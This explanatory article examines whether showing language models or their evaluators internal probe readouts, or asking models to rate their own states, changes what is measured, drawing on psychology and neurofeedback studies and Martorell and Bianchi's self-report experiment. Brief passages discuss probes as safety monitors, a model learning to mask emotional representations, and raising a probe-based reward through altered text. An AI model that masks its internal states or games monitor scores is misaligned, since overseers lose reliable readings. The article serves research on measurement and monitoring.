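# Does showing a model or its evaluator internal readouts change what is being measured?

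## What is an internal readout, and how can showing it change anything?

An internal readout is a number that researchers compute from an AI language model's internal activity while it processes text. They present it as a measurement of some property, such as how positive the model's representation of a sentence is, how deceptive an answer is, or how old the user seems to be. Readouts began as laboratory tools, but developers now also use them as safety monitors, and some experiments show the number to the model or display it beside the conversation. Psychologists know that measuring something in human subjects can change it, an effect they call reactivity. The problem is unusual in language models because computing a readout does not affect the model, and only using it can.

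### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the model adjusts in turn. Activations are different from the model's weights, which are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, worked with an open model, LLaMa2Chat-13B, that has 5,120 activations per token at each layer, so a fifteen-token sentence produces 76,800 activations at a single layer.

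Nobody can read such a list by eye, so researchers look for a direction, which is a fixed list of the same length chosen so that texts with some property lie further along it than texts without. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built one for happiness by having a model answer neutral questions twice, once under an instruction to be happy and once under an instruction to be sad. They averaged the activations over each set of answers and took the difference between the two averages, with some rescaling. The other common method is logistic regression, a standard way to fit a classifier. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the difference of averages depends only on the centres of the two groups, while logistic regression uses every example and can find a direction that separates them better. Both methods produce a probe, a simple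 classifier or direction used to read a concept from activations.

Suppose the list has only three activations, which average (3, 5, 4) on positive sentences and (−3, 5, −4) on negative ones. The difference is (6, 0, 8), and dividing it by its length, 10, gives the direction v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). If a new sentence produces the activations h = (2, 5, −2), its probe score is the projection of h onto v, which is found by multiplying the matching numbers in h and v and adding the products.

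s = h · v = (2 × 0.6) + (5 × 0) + (−2 × 0.8) = −0.4

The average positive sentence scores 5 and the average negative one −5, so this sentence's score of −0.4 is just on the negative side of the midpoint. The second activation is the largest of the three but has no effect on the score.

Experimenters seldom display a raw projection such as −0.4. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, used probes that turn the projection into a probability p that the sentence is positive, and they displayed 100p, rounded down. With the usual formula, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and leaving out the constant that a fitted probe adds, a projection s of −0.4 gives p = 0.401, so the display shows 40. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, instead rescaled each of their readouts so that the median of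 a set of reference sentences was 50 and the 1st and 99th percentiles were 100 points apart. On that scale, 40 is a position ten points below the median, not a probability.

### What a probe score leaves open

An accurate probe does not prove that a model represents a concept or uses it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the probe may respond to something correlated with the concept, as word frequency is with part of speech, and that later layers may never use the information the probe finds. *Representation Without Control* (2026) likewise points out that a readable direction can be a by-product with no influence on what the model writes.

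The usual check is steering. Researchers add the direction, multiplied by some strength, to the activations while the model is running, and look for a change in behaviour. Adding 2v to the toy sentence turns (2, 5, −2) into (3.2, 5, −0.4) and raises the score by 2. The arithmetic guarantees this increase, so the test is whether the model's next sentence is more cheerful.

Changing the internal representations that a readout measures sometimes clearly changes a model's behavior. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted directions for 171 emotion words from Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had the model choose between pairs of activities. The more strongly an activity activated the "blissful" direction, the more often the model chose it (a correlation of 0.71). Steering with that direction raised the steered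 activities by 212 points on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Chen and colleagues changed their chatbot's internal representation of a user to low socioeconomic status. The chatbot had earlier offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but now answered that no direct flights existed.

Probes that read a trait more accurately can still be worse at steering the model. Chen and colleagues' best probes for reading a user's age reached 98% accuracy but succeeded in only 90% of steering trials. A second set, fitted at a different point in the conversation, had slightly lower accuracy (96%) and steered successfully every time, though on only 30 questions.

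### Why an unused reading has no effect

Computing a score doesn't affect the model, because it only involves copying activations that the model has produced anyway and doing some multiplication elsewhere. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers and wrote that "we never influence the model itself by taking measurements with probes". If anything, a probe is less intrusive than a real thermometer, which draws a little heat from the liquid. When researchers fit a probe while the model is still training, however, they must do as Alain and Bengio did and stop the probe's error signal from reaching the model's weights, which a standard software command does.

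In practice, reading activations doesn't even add much time. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that capturing one layer's activations added no measurable delay to single requests and a 0.067% delay to batches of eight.

Rounding differences can be mistaken for reactivity when someone compares a run with a display against a run without one. Computers round differently when they process requests in different batch sizes, so the activations can shift slightly when an evaluator runs the same text through the model a second time. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that this hardly matters for a fixed text, where changes of batch size and number format changed 0.076% of probe verdicts. But rounding can also change which word the model generates. In a common 16-bit format, two runs with different batch sizes had diverged by the twentieth generated token in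 25% of cases, and where the texts had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts differed.

The other complication is that some probes need extra text. Chen and colleagues read a user's attributes by adding "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on) after the user's last message and taking the activations at the end of that phrase. The measurement therefore comes from a slightly different text from the one the user and the chatbot produced.

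### The three routes

A probe doesn't change the model it reads, but people can act on its readings. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how a diagnostic for frozen models has become an active safety monitor, which is meant to trigger a response when it fires. What a model computes depends on its weights and the text in front of it, so a reading can affect the model only by influencing one of these. Even if it influences neither, it can still affect the person who looks at it.

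Text is the most direct route, and it forms a loop. Aoki and colleagues told a model to maximise a score while repeating one fixed sentence, and did not say how they computed the score. After each repetition they put a line such as "Score: 40" into the conversation, for 50 rounds. Write cₜ for the conversation up to round t:

1. The model processes cₜ and produces activations hₜ.
2. The probe turns hₜ into a reading rₜ.
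3. The next conversation, cₜ₊₁, is cₜ followed by the reading rₜ and the model's next reply.

A displayed score of 40 cannot change the activations it was computed from. In models of this type, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, and *Curved Inference* (2025) adds that the vectors for earlier text stay fixed as the conversation grows. The score can change the activations the next time the sentence is repeated, because the repeated tokens come after the score. An instruction at the start of the conversation can shift the first reading too, because it precedes every sentence.

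In this loop, the probe passes only a couple of digits to the model. Given the same conversation up to that point, "Score: 40" has the same effect whether a probe produced the 40 or an experimenter made it up. True scores can have a different effect from invented ones only over several rounds, because true scores follow the activations and invented ones don't. This is why experimenters run comparison sessions with random numbers. A reading can also act through text without the number appearing, as when a monitor fires and the software asks the model to check its last claim.

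The second route is training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false claims by Google's open model Gemma-3-12B. One set of probes flagged claims that were probably made up, and the model then had to maintain, retract or correct each one. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model's weights towards responses that scored well. Because the weights change, the effect carries over into later conversations in which nobody measures anything. During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed each new response. The trained model could therefore raise its score by writing different text, but not by changing its own activations to suit the probe.

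On the third route, the model itself may not change. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard beside a chat window that displayed the chatbot's internal estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence from 0 to 100%. A person who sees these estimates may ask different questions or reach a different conclusion about the same answer. The dashboard also let users "pin" an attribute, which steered the model and changed its activations. Reading the display affected those activations only by influencing the user's decision to steer. With an automatic rule that steers whenever a score crosses a threshold, that decision is made in advance.

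### What a score of 40 may change

The toy sentence had a reading of 40. Suppose the model then sees "Score: 40", repeats the sentence and gets 54. In the three-number example, this happens if the first activation rises from 2 to 3. The projection becomes 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2, and p becomes 0.55.

The state, meaning the property the probe is supposed to capture, may have changed. In that case, the model's representation of the sentence has become more positive, but this wouldn't show that the model is in a better mood. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion directions track whatever emotion is relevant at a given point in the text, including a fictional character's, and found no sign of a lasting emotional state in the assistant's activations.

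Alternatively, the link between state and readout may have changed. Suppose the first activation also rises whenever a conversation contains a lot of digits. Then the activations are again (3, 5, −2) and the reading is again 54, with no change in sentiment. We can't tell the two cases apart from the score alone. The link was imperfect to begin with, since Aoki and colleagues' probes classified an average of 73.1% of test sentences correctly, and it can fail even when no readout is shown. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes, which are fitted once and then left unchanged, on models that had since been trained further. With a common lightweight training method, 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05 on a scale of accuracy where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. New probes fitted to the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information had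 mostly survived, but the old direction no longer matched it.

The model's self-report is another separate quantity. Aoki and colleagues asked the model whether the sentence was negative or positive, and kept the question and answer out of the feedback loop. Martorell and Bianchi asked models how happy they were "right now, from 0 to 9", and compared the rating with the probe score. If the model is told that the 40 measures positivity (experimenters call this disclosure) and is asked again, it may answer "negative" simply because 40 is less than 50. The report would then agree with the probe, but the agreement would not confirm anything. Training can also make the report and probe disagree. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* warns that teaching a model to suppress emotional expression may leave the underlying representations in place and teach it to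 mask them.

Finally, the evaluator's verdict may change, even if the model never sees the number. Suppose an evaluator reads the reply "It was a pleasant enough film" and calls it mildly positive. If a 40 were displayed beside the reply, the same evaluator might decide that the model is hiding a dislike, especially if nobody has explained whether 40 is a probability or a distance from the median. The evaluator might then ask, "What bothered you about it?" That question leads the model to dwell on the film's faults, the next reading drops to 30, and the evaluator takes the drop as confirmation.

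## How do psychology and neuroscience study measurement that changes its object?

Psychologists measure people mostly by asking questions, and a question gives a person something new to think about. An evaluator who asks "What bothered you about it?" and treats the gloomier answer as evidence is making a mistake that psychologists have studied since the mid-twentieth century. Researchers who work on language models have borrowed many methods from this literature, including showing subjects a score computed from their own internal activity.

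### People who know that someone is measuring them

In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962), Martin Orne described looking for a task so pointless that participants would refuse to do it. He gave them about 2,000 sheets of additions, took away their watches and said he would come back eventually. After five and a half hours, Orne gave up. He then told participants to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they did that for hours too. Orne concluded that participants try to work out what an experiment is for and then try to help it succeed. He called the cues they rely on demand characteristics. If someone reports feeling calmer after a relaxation exercise, the exercise may have worked, or the person may have guessed that the experimenter expected that answer.

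One remedy is to measure people's behavior without asking them about it. *Unobtrusive Measures* (Webb, Campbell and colleagues, 1966) collects ways of doing this. Its best-known example comes from a Chicago museum, where staff had to replace the floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks every six weeks, while tiles elsewhere lasted for years. Counting the worn tiles later doesn't change how visitors walk, and a probe score that nobody uses is unobtrusive in the same way. But worn tiles don't show why people stopped there, and unobtrusive measures usually have this limitation.

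### Two experiments on reporting feelings

Researchers who want to know whether asking about a feeling changes it need a way to measure the feeling without asking. In *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, Kassam and Mendes (2013) measured responses of the heart and blood vessels. The 102 participants in their analysis first rested for five minutes. About half then rated how strongly they felt emotions such as anger, shame and happiness, and how far they agreed with statements such as "I feel small". The others answered the same number of questions, on the same scales, about their use of technology.

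Everyone then counted backwards in sevens or thirteens from a five-digit number. In the anger condition, an evaluator criticised their performance over an intercom, sounding annoyed and incompetent. In the shame condition, the evaluator gave the same criticism warmly, so that participants would blame themselves. A control group worked alone with a computer and received no criticism. Participants then completed the same questionnaires again and repeated strings of digits in reverse for an experimenter who spoke neutrally. The comparison used the bodily measurements from this last task.

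Among the angered participants, cardiac output (the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute) rose by 1.74 litres above its resting level in those who had answered questions about technology, but by only 0.35 litres in those who had reported their emotions. Resistance in the small blood vessels fell in the technology group and rose in the emotion group. The emotion questionnaire made no detectable difference to either measure in the shame and control conditions. Observers watching silent videos of the participants also detected no effect of the questionnaire.

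The cardiac result is strong for an experiment of this size (p < 0.001), but it comes from only 17 angered people who reported their emotions and 18 who didn't. Kassam and Mendes suspect that the questions made angry people brood, whereas ashamed people were already thinking about themselves. They didn't test for brooding, and they acknowledge that the shame condition may just have been weaker. They also can't tell whether the emotion ratings or the statements caused the effect, because the same people answered both.

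The other experiment suggests that naming an emotion can dampen the response to it. In *Putting Feelings into Words* (2007), Lieberman and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them photographs of frightened or angry faces. Participants chose which of two words below each face, such as "scared" and "angry", fitted it. In a comparison task, they saw the same kind of face but chose between a man's and a woman's name. Both tasks required looking at an upsetting face and choosing between two words, but only the first required naming the emotion.

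Choosing an emotion word reduced activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional responses. It also increased activity in part of the right prefrontal cortex that researchers associate with inhibition and with putting emotional information into symbols, according to the review *Talking Cure Models*. People with a larger prefrontal increase tended to have a larger drop in the amygdala. This correlation is consistent with the idea that the prefrontal region damps the amygdala, but doesn't establish it.

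Lieberman's participants named the emotion on someone else's face, which is not quite self-report. *Cognitive strategies to regulate emotions* describes a study closer to self-report, in which people rated their own emotional experience while looking at negative pictures, and their amygdala activity also fell. In *Affect labeling* (Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory, 2022), 63 people chose a label for their own feeling during an unpleasant picture, just after it or ten seconds later. Labelling reduced distress at all three times.

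But the effect doesn't always go that way. *Affect Labeling During Pictorial Encoding Enhances Their Recognition and Reduces Amygdalar Responses* reports that labelling increased the amygdala's response when people first saw a negative picture, and decreased it only when they later tried to recognise the picture. Kassam and Mendes's angry participants showed a more strained vascular response after reporting. A researcher therefore can't correct for reactivity by subtracting a standard amount, because even the direction of the effect depends on the emotion, the timing and the comparison task.

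### Solomon's four groups

Many studies measure people before and after a treatment. If the first measurement changes how people respond to the treatment, the result holds only for people who have had that measurement. Richard Solomon proposed a way to detect this in *An Extension of Control Group Design* (1949). His design randomly assigns people to four groups, only two of which get the first measurement.

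Suppose the treatment is a sad film and the test is a questionnaire that scores sadness from 0 to 100. The scores in this table are invented.

| Group | Questionnaire before | Film | Sadness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes (average 38) | yes | 70 |
| 2 | yes (average 38) | no | 45 |
| 3 | no | yes | 55 |
| 4 | no | no | 40 |

Groups 3 and 4 differ only in the film, and neither filled in an earlier questionnaire. The film therefore raised sadness by 55 − 40 = 15 in people who had not been measured beforehand. Groups 2 and 4 did not see the film and differ only in the earlier questionnaire, so answering it raised later sadness by 45 − 40 = 5.

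The difference between Groups 1 and 2 is the film's effect on people who have already answered the questionnaire. It is 70 − 45 = 25 points, 10 more than the effect on people who haven't.

interaction = (70 − 45) − (55 − 40) = 10

Statisticians call this an interaction, and here it means the questionnaire made people more sensitive to the film. A study with only the first two groups would have found an effect of 25 points but could not have shown that 10 of them depended on the questionnaire.

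Group 4 also helps estimate the effect of time. Because assignment was random, its members would probably have averaged about 38 too if they had answered the questionnaire at the start. They scored 40 at the end with no film and no earlier questionnaire, so about 2 points came from the passage of time. The 32-point rise in Group 1 then breaks down into 15 points for the film, 5 for the earlier questionnaire, an extra 10 for combining the two, and 2 for time.

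The design needs many participants. If each group has n people and scores have a standard deviation of σ, the estimate of the film's effect from Groups 3 and 4 has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The interaction combines four averages instead of two, so its standard error is σ√(4/n), about 1.4 times as large. An experimenter needs twice as many people in every group to estimate the interaction as precisely. Interactions are also often smaller than the effects they modify, which makes them harder to detect.

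Solomon's design also can't show whether the final questionnaire changes sadness as people fill it in, because all four groups answer it. Kassam and Mendes's experiment avoids this problem. It has the same two-by-two layout, with anger and control conditions each run with and without emotion questions, but the outcome is a bodily measurement taken from everyone.

### Showing people a score from their own brains

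In neurofeedback, researchers compute a score from a person's brain activity, show it to them immediately, and ask them to change it. In older forms, the score tracks something simple, such as the strength of one brain rhythm. Decoded neurofeedback computes the score with a classifier fitted to a pattern of activity, which makes it the closest human analogue to showing a language model a probe score.

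Shibata and colleagues used it to train vision in *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation* (2011). The procedure went roughly as follows:

1. Participants lay in a scanner and looked at striped patterns in three fixed orientations, 60 degrees apart, while the scanner recorded activity in their visual cortex.
2. The researchers fitted a classifier that took a pattern of activity and returned the likelihood of each orientation.
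3. On later days the participants saw no stripes. The researchers chose one orientation as the target, didn't tell the participants which, and asked them to regulate their brain activity somehow so as to make a disc on the screen as large as possible.
4. On each trial the classifier computed how closely the current activity matched the target, and the software drew a larger disc for a closer match.
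5. Participants found by trial and error what enlarged the disc, and bigger discs earned them more money.
6. Finally, with the feedback switched off, they took a test of how well they could see all three orientations.

The review *Real-Time fMRI in Neuroscience Research* reports that the participants had become better at seeing the target orientation than the other two, without knowing which one was the target. The final vision test makes the result convincing because it doesn't use the classifier. A bigger disc shows only that the classifier's output rose, which might happen for many reasons.

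A later experiment applied the method to confidence, which is closer to a self-report. *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* describes training ten people to produce the brain patterns that go with high or low confidence in what they see. Each person trained for two days in each direction, with the order counterbalanced. A day had about ten runs of 16 trials, so each person saw roughly 320 discs per direction. The training changed how confident people were but not how accurate, which rules out the explanation that they felt surer because they were seeing better.

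When the experimenters asked participants how they had enlarged the disc, the answers included counting, concentrating on the disc and thinking about food. Months later, nine of them tried to guess which group they had been in and did no better than chance. Nine guesses are weak evidence, but along with the odd strategies, they suggest that people can learn to change a readout without knowing what it measures. Aoki and colleagues similarly told their language model to maximise a score without telling it what the score measured.

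### How much survives a sham?

People who receive neurofeedback also encounter impressive equipment, an encouraging trainer and hours of practice at sitting still. To separate the effects of these from the effect of the feedback, researchers give a comparison group false, or sham, feedback. In *Neurofeedback-Linked Suppression of Cortical β Bursts Speeds Up Movement Initiation*, the control group saw scores computed from earlier recordings of other people. Such scores rise and fall as a brain signal does, but participants can't influence them. Giving the control group no feedback doesn't work well because, as the paper points out, participants and experimenters would then know who was in which group.

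The longest dispute over sham feedback concerns attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which clinicians have treated with neurofeedback for decades. In *Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, Westwood, Aggensteiner and colleagues pooled randomised trials and measured the benefit as the treated group's extra improvement divided by the spread of scores before treatment. On this measure, their research group's 2013 analysis had found a benefit of 0.59 when raters were close to the treatment and probably knew which children had received it, and 0.29 when raters probably didn't know. Part of the apparent benefit therefore came from how the raters scored the children. The new analysis covers 38 trials, and in the 20 with probably blinded ratings of overall symptoms, the benefit was 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.18).

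The Neurofeedback Collaborative Group (2020), in *Double-Blind Placebo-Controlled Randomized Clinical Trial of Neurofeedback*, randomised 144 children with ADHD to neurofeedback or a control treatment. The later follow-up *Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (2023) explains that the two treatments looked identical and ran for 38 sessions, but the control children's rewards depended on another child's recorded brain activity. Clinicians judged that 61% of the treated children and 54% of the controls had responded, a difference that chance could easily explain. Because most children in both groups improved, a study without a control group would have made neurofeedback look effective.

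Defenders of neurofeedback reply that such trials tested it badly. *The Fallacy of Sham-Controlled Neurofeedback Trials* (2018) examined six sham-controlled trials that had checked whether participants learned to control their brain activity, and found that they hadn't in any of the six. On this view, the training broke the basic rules of learning by reward, so participants never received the treatment and the trials couldn't show that it fails. The complaint has some merit. Some systems adjust the target automatically so that patients succeed on 60 or 70% of attempts, and *What learning theories can teach us in designing neurofeedback treatments* objects that patients then get rewards even for doing nothing, or for doing worse than the day before.

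Sham feedback can also cause problems of its own. *Neurofeedback in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)* describes an epilepsy trial in which patients and their trainer spotted the sham sessions and refused to continue. It also reports that in earlier trials up to 80% of people who received real feedback believed they were getting the placebo. A child who thinks the feedback is fake may well stop trying. Schummer and Sguigna's (2024) critical review of the 144-child trial goes further, listing "call for retraction" among its keywords.

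A recent trial in children with ADHD, *A double‐blind randomized controlled trial of personalized upper‐alpha neurofeedback in children* (Wang, Hui and colleagues, 2026), bears directly on the argument about learning. Each child's target rhythm was recalculated before every session. The children steered an animated aeroplane whose forward movement depended on their own brain rhythms or, in the sham group, on another child's recording. This time most of the treated children learned, with 21 of the 26 meeting the criterion for learning, against 8 of the 22 in the sham group. Parents' guesses about which treatment their child had received were close to chance. Symptoms fell substantially in both groups, with no difference between them.

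With only 48 children, the trial could reliably detect only a large advantage (about 0.83 standard deviations), so a modest one remains possible. Westwood and colleagues did find a benefit of 0.21 in trials that used well-established protocols, though they doubt that an improvement that small matters to patients. In the five trials that demonstrated learning, the benefit was 0.23, with an interval that just included zero. Defenders of neurofeedback can fairly say that the question is still open. But the large improvements that made it popular appear equally in children whose feedback came from someone else's brain, which makes it hard to believe that controlling the signal produced them.

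The sham group's brain activity had no effect on the aeroplane, yet 36.4% of these children met the criterion for having learned, so a brain reading can move in the desired direction without real feedback. Instructions can move it too. The experiment in *Neurofeedback and attention modulate somatosensory alpha oscillations but not pain perception* controlled for this by training the same people in two opposite directions and pairing each with a sham session that used the same instruction, such as "focus attention on your right hand". Any effect of the instruction alone should then also appear in the sham session. The brain rhythm changed, but the pain it was supposed to influence did not.

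### A machine that measures nothing

In neurofeedback the readout is real, but the participant may not know what it means. *The Bogus Pipeline* (1971), by Edward Jones and Harold Sigall, describes a procedure with a fake readout that the experimenter explains to the participant. The experimenter attaches electrodes to the participant and says the machine detects tiny muscle movements that reveal a person's true attitudes. To demonstrate this, the experimenter asks a few questions that the participant already answered on a form, which the experimenters have secretly copied. Each time, the needle moves to the participant's earlier answer. The participant then predicts what the machine will show on new questions, and these predictions are the data.

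Sigall and Richard Page used the procedure in *Current Stereotypes* (1971) to ask white American students about ethnic groups. Students who believed the machine worked described Black Americans less favourably than students who answered in the ordinary way. Neal Roese and David Jamieson pooled 31 published reports in *Twenty Years of Bogus Pipeline Research* (1993) and found that, on the whole, the procedure makes answers less socially desirable.

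Jones and Sigall argued that people become more honest because nobody wants a machine to catch them lying. But participants had to predict a needle's reading, and someone who has heard that most people harbour hidden prejudice might predict a prejudiced reading without looking inward, as Orne's helpful participants would. Researchers can separate the two explanations when they can check whether the answers are true. Richard Evans and colleagues, in *Increasing the Validity of Self-Reports of Smoking Behavior in Children* (1977), found that children reported more smoking after learning that a saliva sample could reveal it, and a real saliva test can show whether such admissions are true. There is usually no such test for an attitude or a feeling.

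## Does asking a model about its state change the state?

Kassam and Mendes could tell that a questionnaire had changed their angry participants because they also took a measurement that involved no questions. Similarly, a probe can read a language model's activations whether or not anyone asks it a question. Martorell and Bianchi used probes to compare conversations that continued normally with copies in which someone asked the model to rate its own state. The model never saw a probe score, so any change came from the question. Experiments that show a model its scores need this comparison as a baseline, because they usually ask questions too.

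### One conversation, two continuations

The experiment covered eight open models: three from the LLaMA family (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters), four from Gemma (1, 4, 12 and 27 billion) and one from Qwen (7 billion). Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns. Four probes read its wellbeing (happy or sad), interest (interested or bored), focus (focused or distracted) and impulsivity (impulsive or planning). This gave 32 combinations of model and concept.

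At each turn, the researchers added a question to a copy of the conversation, asking the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9. They compared probe scores from three places:

- **Before the question:** the average score over the model's latest reply.
- **After the question:** the score at the marker that opens the model's answer, before it has produced a digit.
- **After an ordinary message:** the score at the same kind of marker when the user simply sends the next message in the conversation.

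The last two scores come from the same position in the chat format and follow the same reply. Only the user's latest message differs.

The probes passed two checks beforehand. In the first, another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read pairs of replies that the researchers had steered in opposite directions and picked the one that sounded happier, more focused and so on. It was right 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and concept. In the second, the researchers told each model mid-conversation to reply as happily as possible or in the opposite way, then removed the instruction and ran the probe on the reply. The scores differed in the right direction in all 32 combinations, though one difference was too small to be reliable.

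### A shift of three standard deviations

Martorell and Bianchi measured how far the question displaced a reading by comparing it with the reading after an ordinary message:

displacement = (average after the question − average after an ordinary message) / standard deviation after an ordinary message

Suppose the wellbeing score averages 0.40 after ordinary messages, with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.05, and 0.26 after the rating question. The displacement is (0.26 − 0.40) / 0.05 = −2.8 SD. These scores are invented, but the experiment found about the same displacement for wellbeing. The median displacement across the 32 combinations, ignoring direction, was 3.1 SD, and the question had a detectable effect in every combination.

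On average, asking models about their state made them look less happy, less interested, less focused and more impulsive. Some effects differed between models. For example, the focus reading fell by 4.8 SD in LLaMA 3B but rose by 3.8 SD in Gemma 27B.

The rating question removed most of the information about which conversations had high wellbeing scores, so researchers can't correct for it by adding a constant to every score. That would work if every score had fallen by the same amount, such as 2.8 SD, because the conversations would have kept their order. Martorell and Bianchi checked the order by correlating scores across conversations. The score at the opening of one ordinary reply had a median correlation of 0.50 with the score at the opening of the next. The score after the rating question had a correlation of only 0.12 with the score after an ordinary message, even though both followed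 the same reply.

The ratings tracked the probe's reading after the question more closely than its reading before it. The earlier reading explained 2.0% of the variation in a model's ratings within a conversation, and the later one explained 13.6%, equivalent to correlations of about 0.14 and 0.37. Each percentage includes only the combinations with a significant positive link at that position, which inflates both. Over all 32 combinations, the percentages are 1.0% and 8.4%.

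The next table shows averages over the eight models. The last two columns show how many SDs the rating changes for each SD of the probe score, after removing the general drift over the ten turns.

| Concept | Displacement by the question about the state (SD) | Displacement by a question about length (SD) | Link between rating and probe before the question | Link after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
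| Wellbeing | −2.81 | −2.85 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | −5.27 | −5.23 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | −1.10 | −1.44 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | +2.96 | +2.74 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

When Martorell and Bianchi took the earlier reading from a single token at the start of the reply, instead of averaging over the whole reply, its link with the rating stayed close to the lower figures (0.14 for wellbeing and at most 0.04 for the others). This suggests that the later reading's stronger link with the rating isn't just due to coming from a single token.

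Another possible explanation is that the question asks how the model feels now, not how it felt during its last reply. The researchers therefore also asked the model to rate how it had felt while writing that reply. The link with the earlier reading rose by at most 0.05.

Removing the drift matters because ratings and readings often moved in opposite directions. Between the first turn and the tenth, wellbeing ratings rose by 0.70 points on average, while the wellbeing reading before the question fell by 0.63 SD. Interest and focus showed the same pattern. Someone relying on the ratings would have concluded that the models were enjoying the conversations more and more, the opposite of what they would have concluded from the probes.

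### What steering adds

Martorell and Bianchi tested whether the activations along a probe's direction influence the rating by steering each model towards one pole of the concept and then towards the other. They steered throughout the conversation, the question and the start of the answer. The rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations, and it moved in the opposite direction in two. The average change was 2.1 points for wellbeing and about one point for each of the other concepts.

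Pushing a model's activations hard in any direction might change the digit it outputs, so the researchers repeated the test in two models with 20 random directions of the same length. In LLaMA 3B, the probe's direction moved the rating more than any of the random ones did for interest, focus and impulsivity. For wellbeing, seven random directions moved it more. In LLaMA 1B, the probe's direction moved the rating more than every random direction only for wellbeing. The effect is therefore real in some cases, but a change in the rating after steering isn't enough to show that the model used that state to produce its rating.

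The most informative test varied which part of the conversation was steered. In LLaMA 3B, steering only the reply before the question moved the probe score over that reply by 9 to 16 times its normal standard deviation, but changed the later rating by at most 0.05 points. Steering from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the effect of steering throughout. The focus rating was a partial exception. Steering everything before the question changed it by 0.81 points, compared with 2.75 for steering throughout.

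If the rating reflected the model's state during the preceding reply, a very large change to its activations during that reply should have affected the rating. At least in this model, the rating seems to depend mainly on what the model computes after reading the question.

### Is it the subject of the question or the demand for a number?

The displacement is hard to interpret as a change in happiness caused by asking the model about its happiness, because other questions had nearly the same effect. When Martorell and Bianchi asked for a rating of a reply's length, the four probes moved almost exactly as far as when they asked about the states themselves. Questions about formality, the previous reply, the assistant in the third person, and the user had similar effects. Median displacements ranged from 2.8 to 3.1 SD across the six questions.

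The shift is also suspiciously large. Telling a model to reply in the happiest way possible, rather than the opposite way, separated its wellbeing scores by a median of 3.1 SD. The length question lowered the wellbeing reading by 2.85 SD. For interest, the contrasting instructions produced a gap of 2.2 SD, and the length question produced a shift of 5.2 SD. The comparison is rough because the SDs come from different positions in the text, but it is hard to believe that asking a model about length makes it more bored than telling it to be bored does.

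A more mundane explanation is that all six questions asked for a rating. The researchers built the probes from ordinary prose answers, and a model's activations may differ in many ways when it is about to produce a single digit. Some of those differences may happen to lie along the probes' directions, which would change the reading without any change in the state. This is a general problem with using probes on text unlike the text they were built from. Researchers could help separate the explanations by asking the model how it feels but requesting an answer in words, and by asking a question whose answer is a digit but not a rating, such as how many legs a spider has.

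The stronger correlation between the rating and the later reading has a similar weakness. The later reading, taken after the question, comes from the middle layers during the same pass through the model that produces the digit. If the model is already forming the answer 8 for happiness, its activations may lie further towards "happy" for that reason alone. The correlation would then be between an early stage of the answer and the finished answer, not between the answer and an independent state.

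Martorell and Bianchi found that the link between the wellbeing rating and the wellbeing reading depends on which question comes before the reading. The link was 0.33 when the reading followed the wellbeing question, but only 0.07 when it followed the length question at the same turn. So not every displaced reading predicts the rating equally well. The shared pass could still explain the link, because the model produces a different answer after the length question.

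The question also doesn't erase everything that came before it. The correlation between the rating and the later reading rose from 0.14 at the first turn to 0.30 over the last four turns. If the question had replaced the model's state, the correlation shouldn't have depended on the length of the conversation.

The experiment gives strong evidence that a rating question changes the reading, and weaker evidence that it changes the state. Either way, the ratings contain very little information about the model's state before the question.

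### Larger models and an earlier version of the paper

The displacement shrinks a little in larger models, by 0.28 SD per doubling of size in LLaMA and 0.11 SD in Gemma, but it still averages more than 3 SD over the four concepts in Gemma 27B. The link between the rating and the reading taken before the question does not reliably improve with size in either family. Models far larger than 27 billion parameters could behave differently, but the trend so far gives no particular reason to expect it.

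An earlier version of the paper, which concentrated on LLaMA 3B and used 40 conversations, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The model's most likely answer barely varied from turn to turn, so Martorell and Bianchi averaged the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives a 60% chance to 7 and a 40% chance to 8, the rating is 7.4. These ratings correlated with the probe scores from before the question at 0.40 to 0.76. Steering also moved the ratings as expected, and the paper concluded that the model had a causal form of introspection that could improve with size. In LLaMA 8B, the correlations reached 0.93 for wellbeing and 0.96 for interest.

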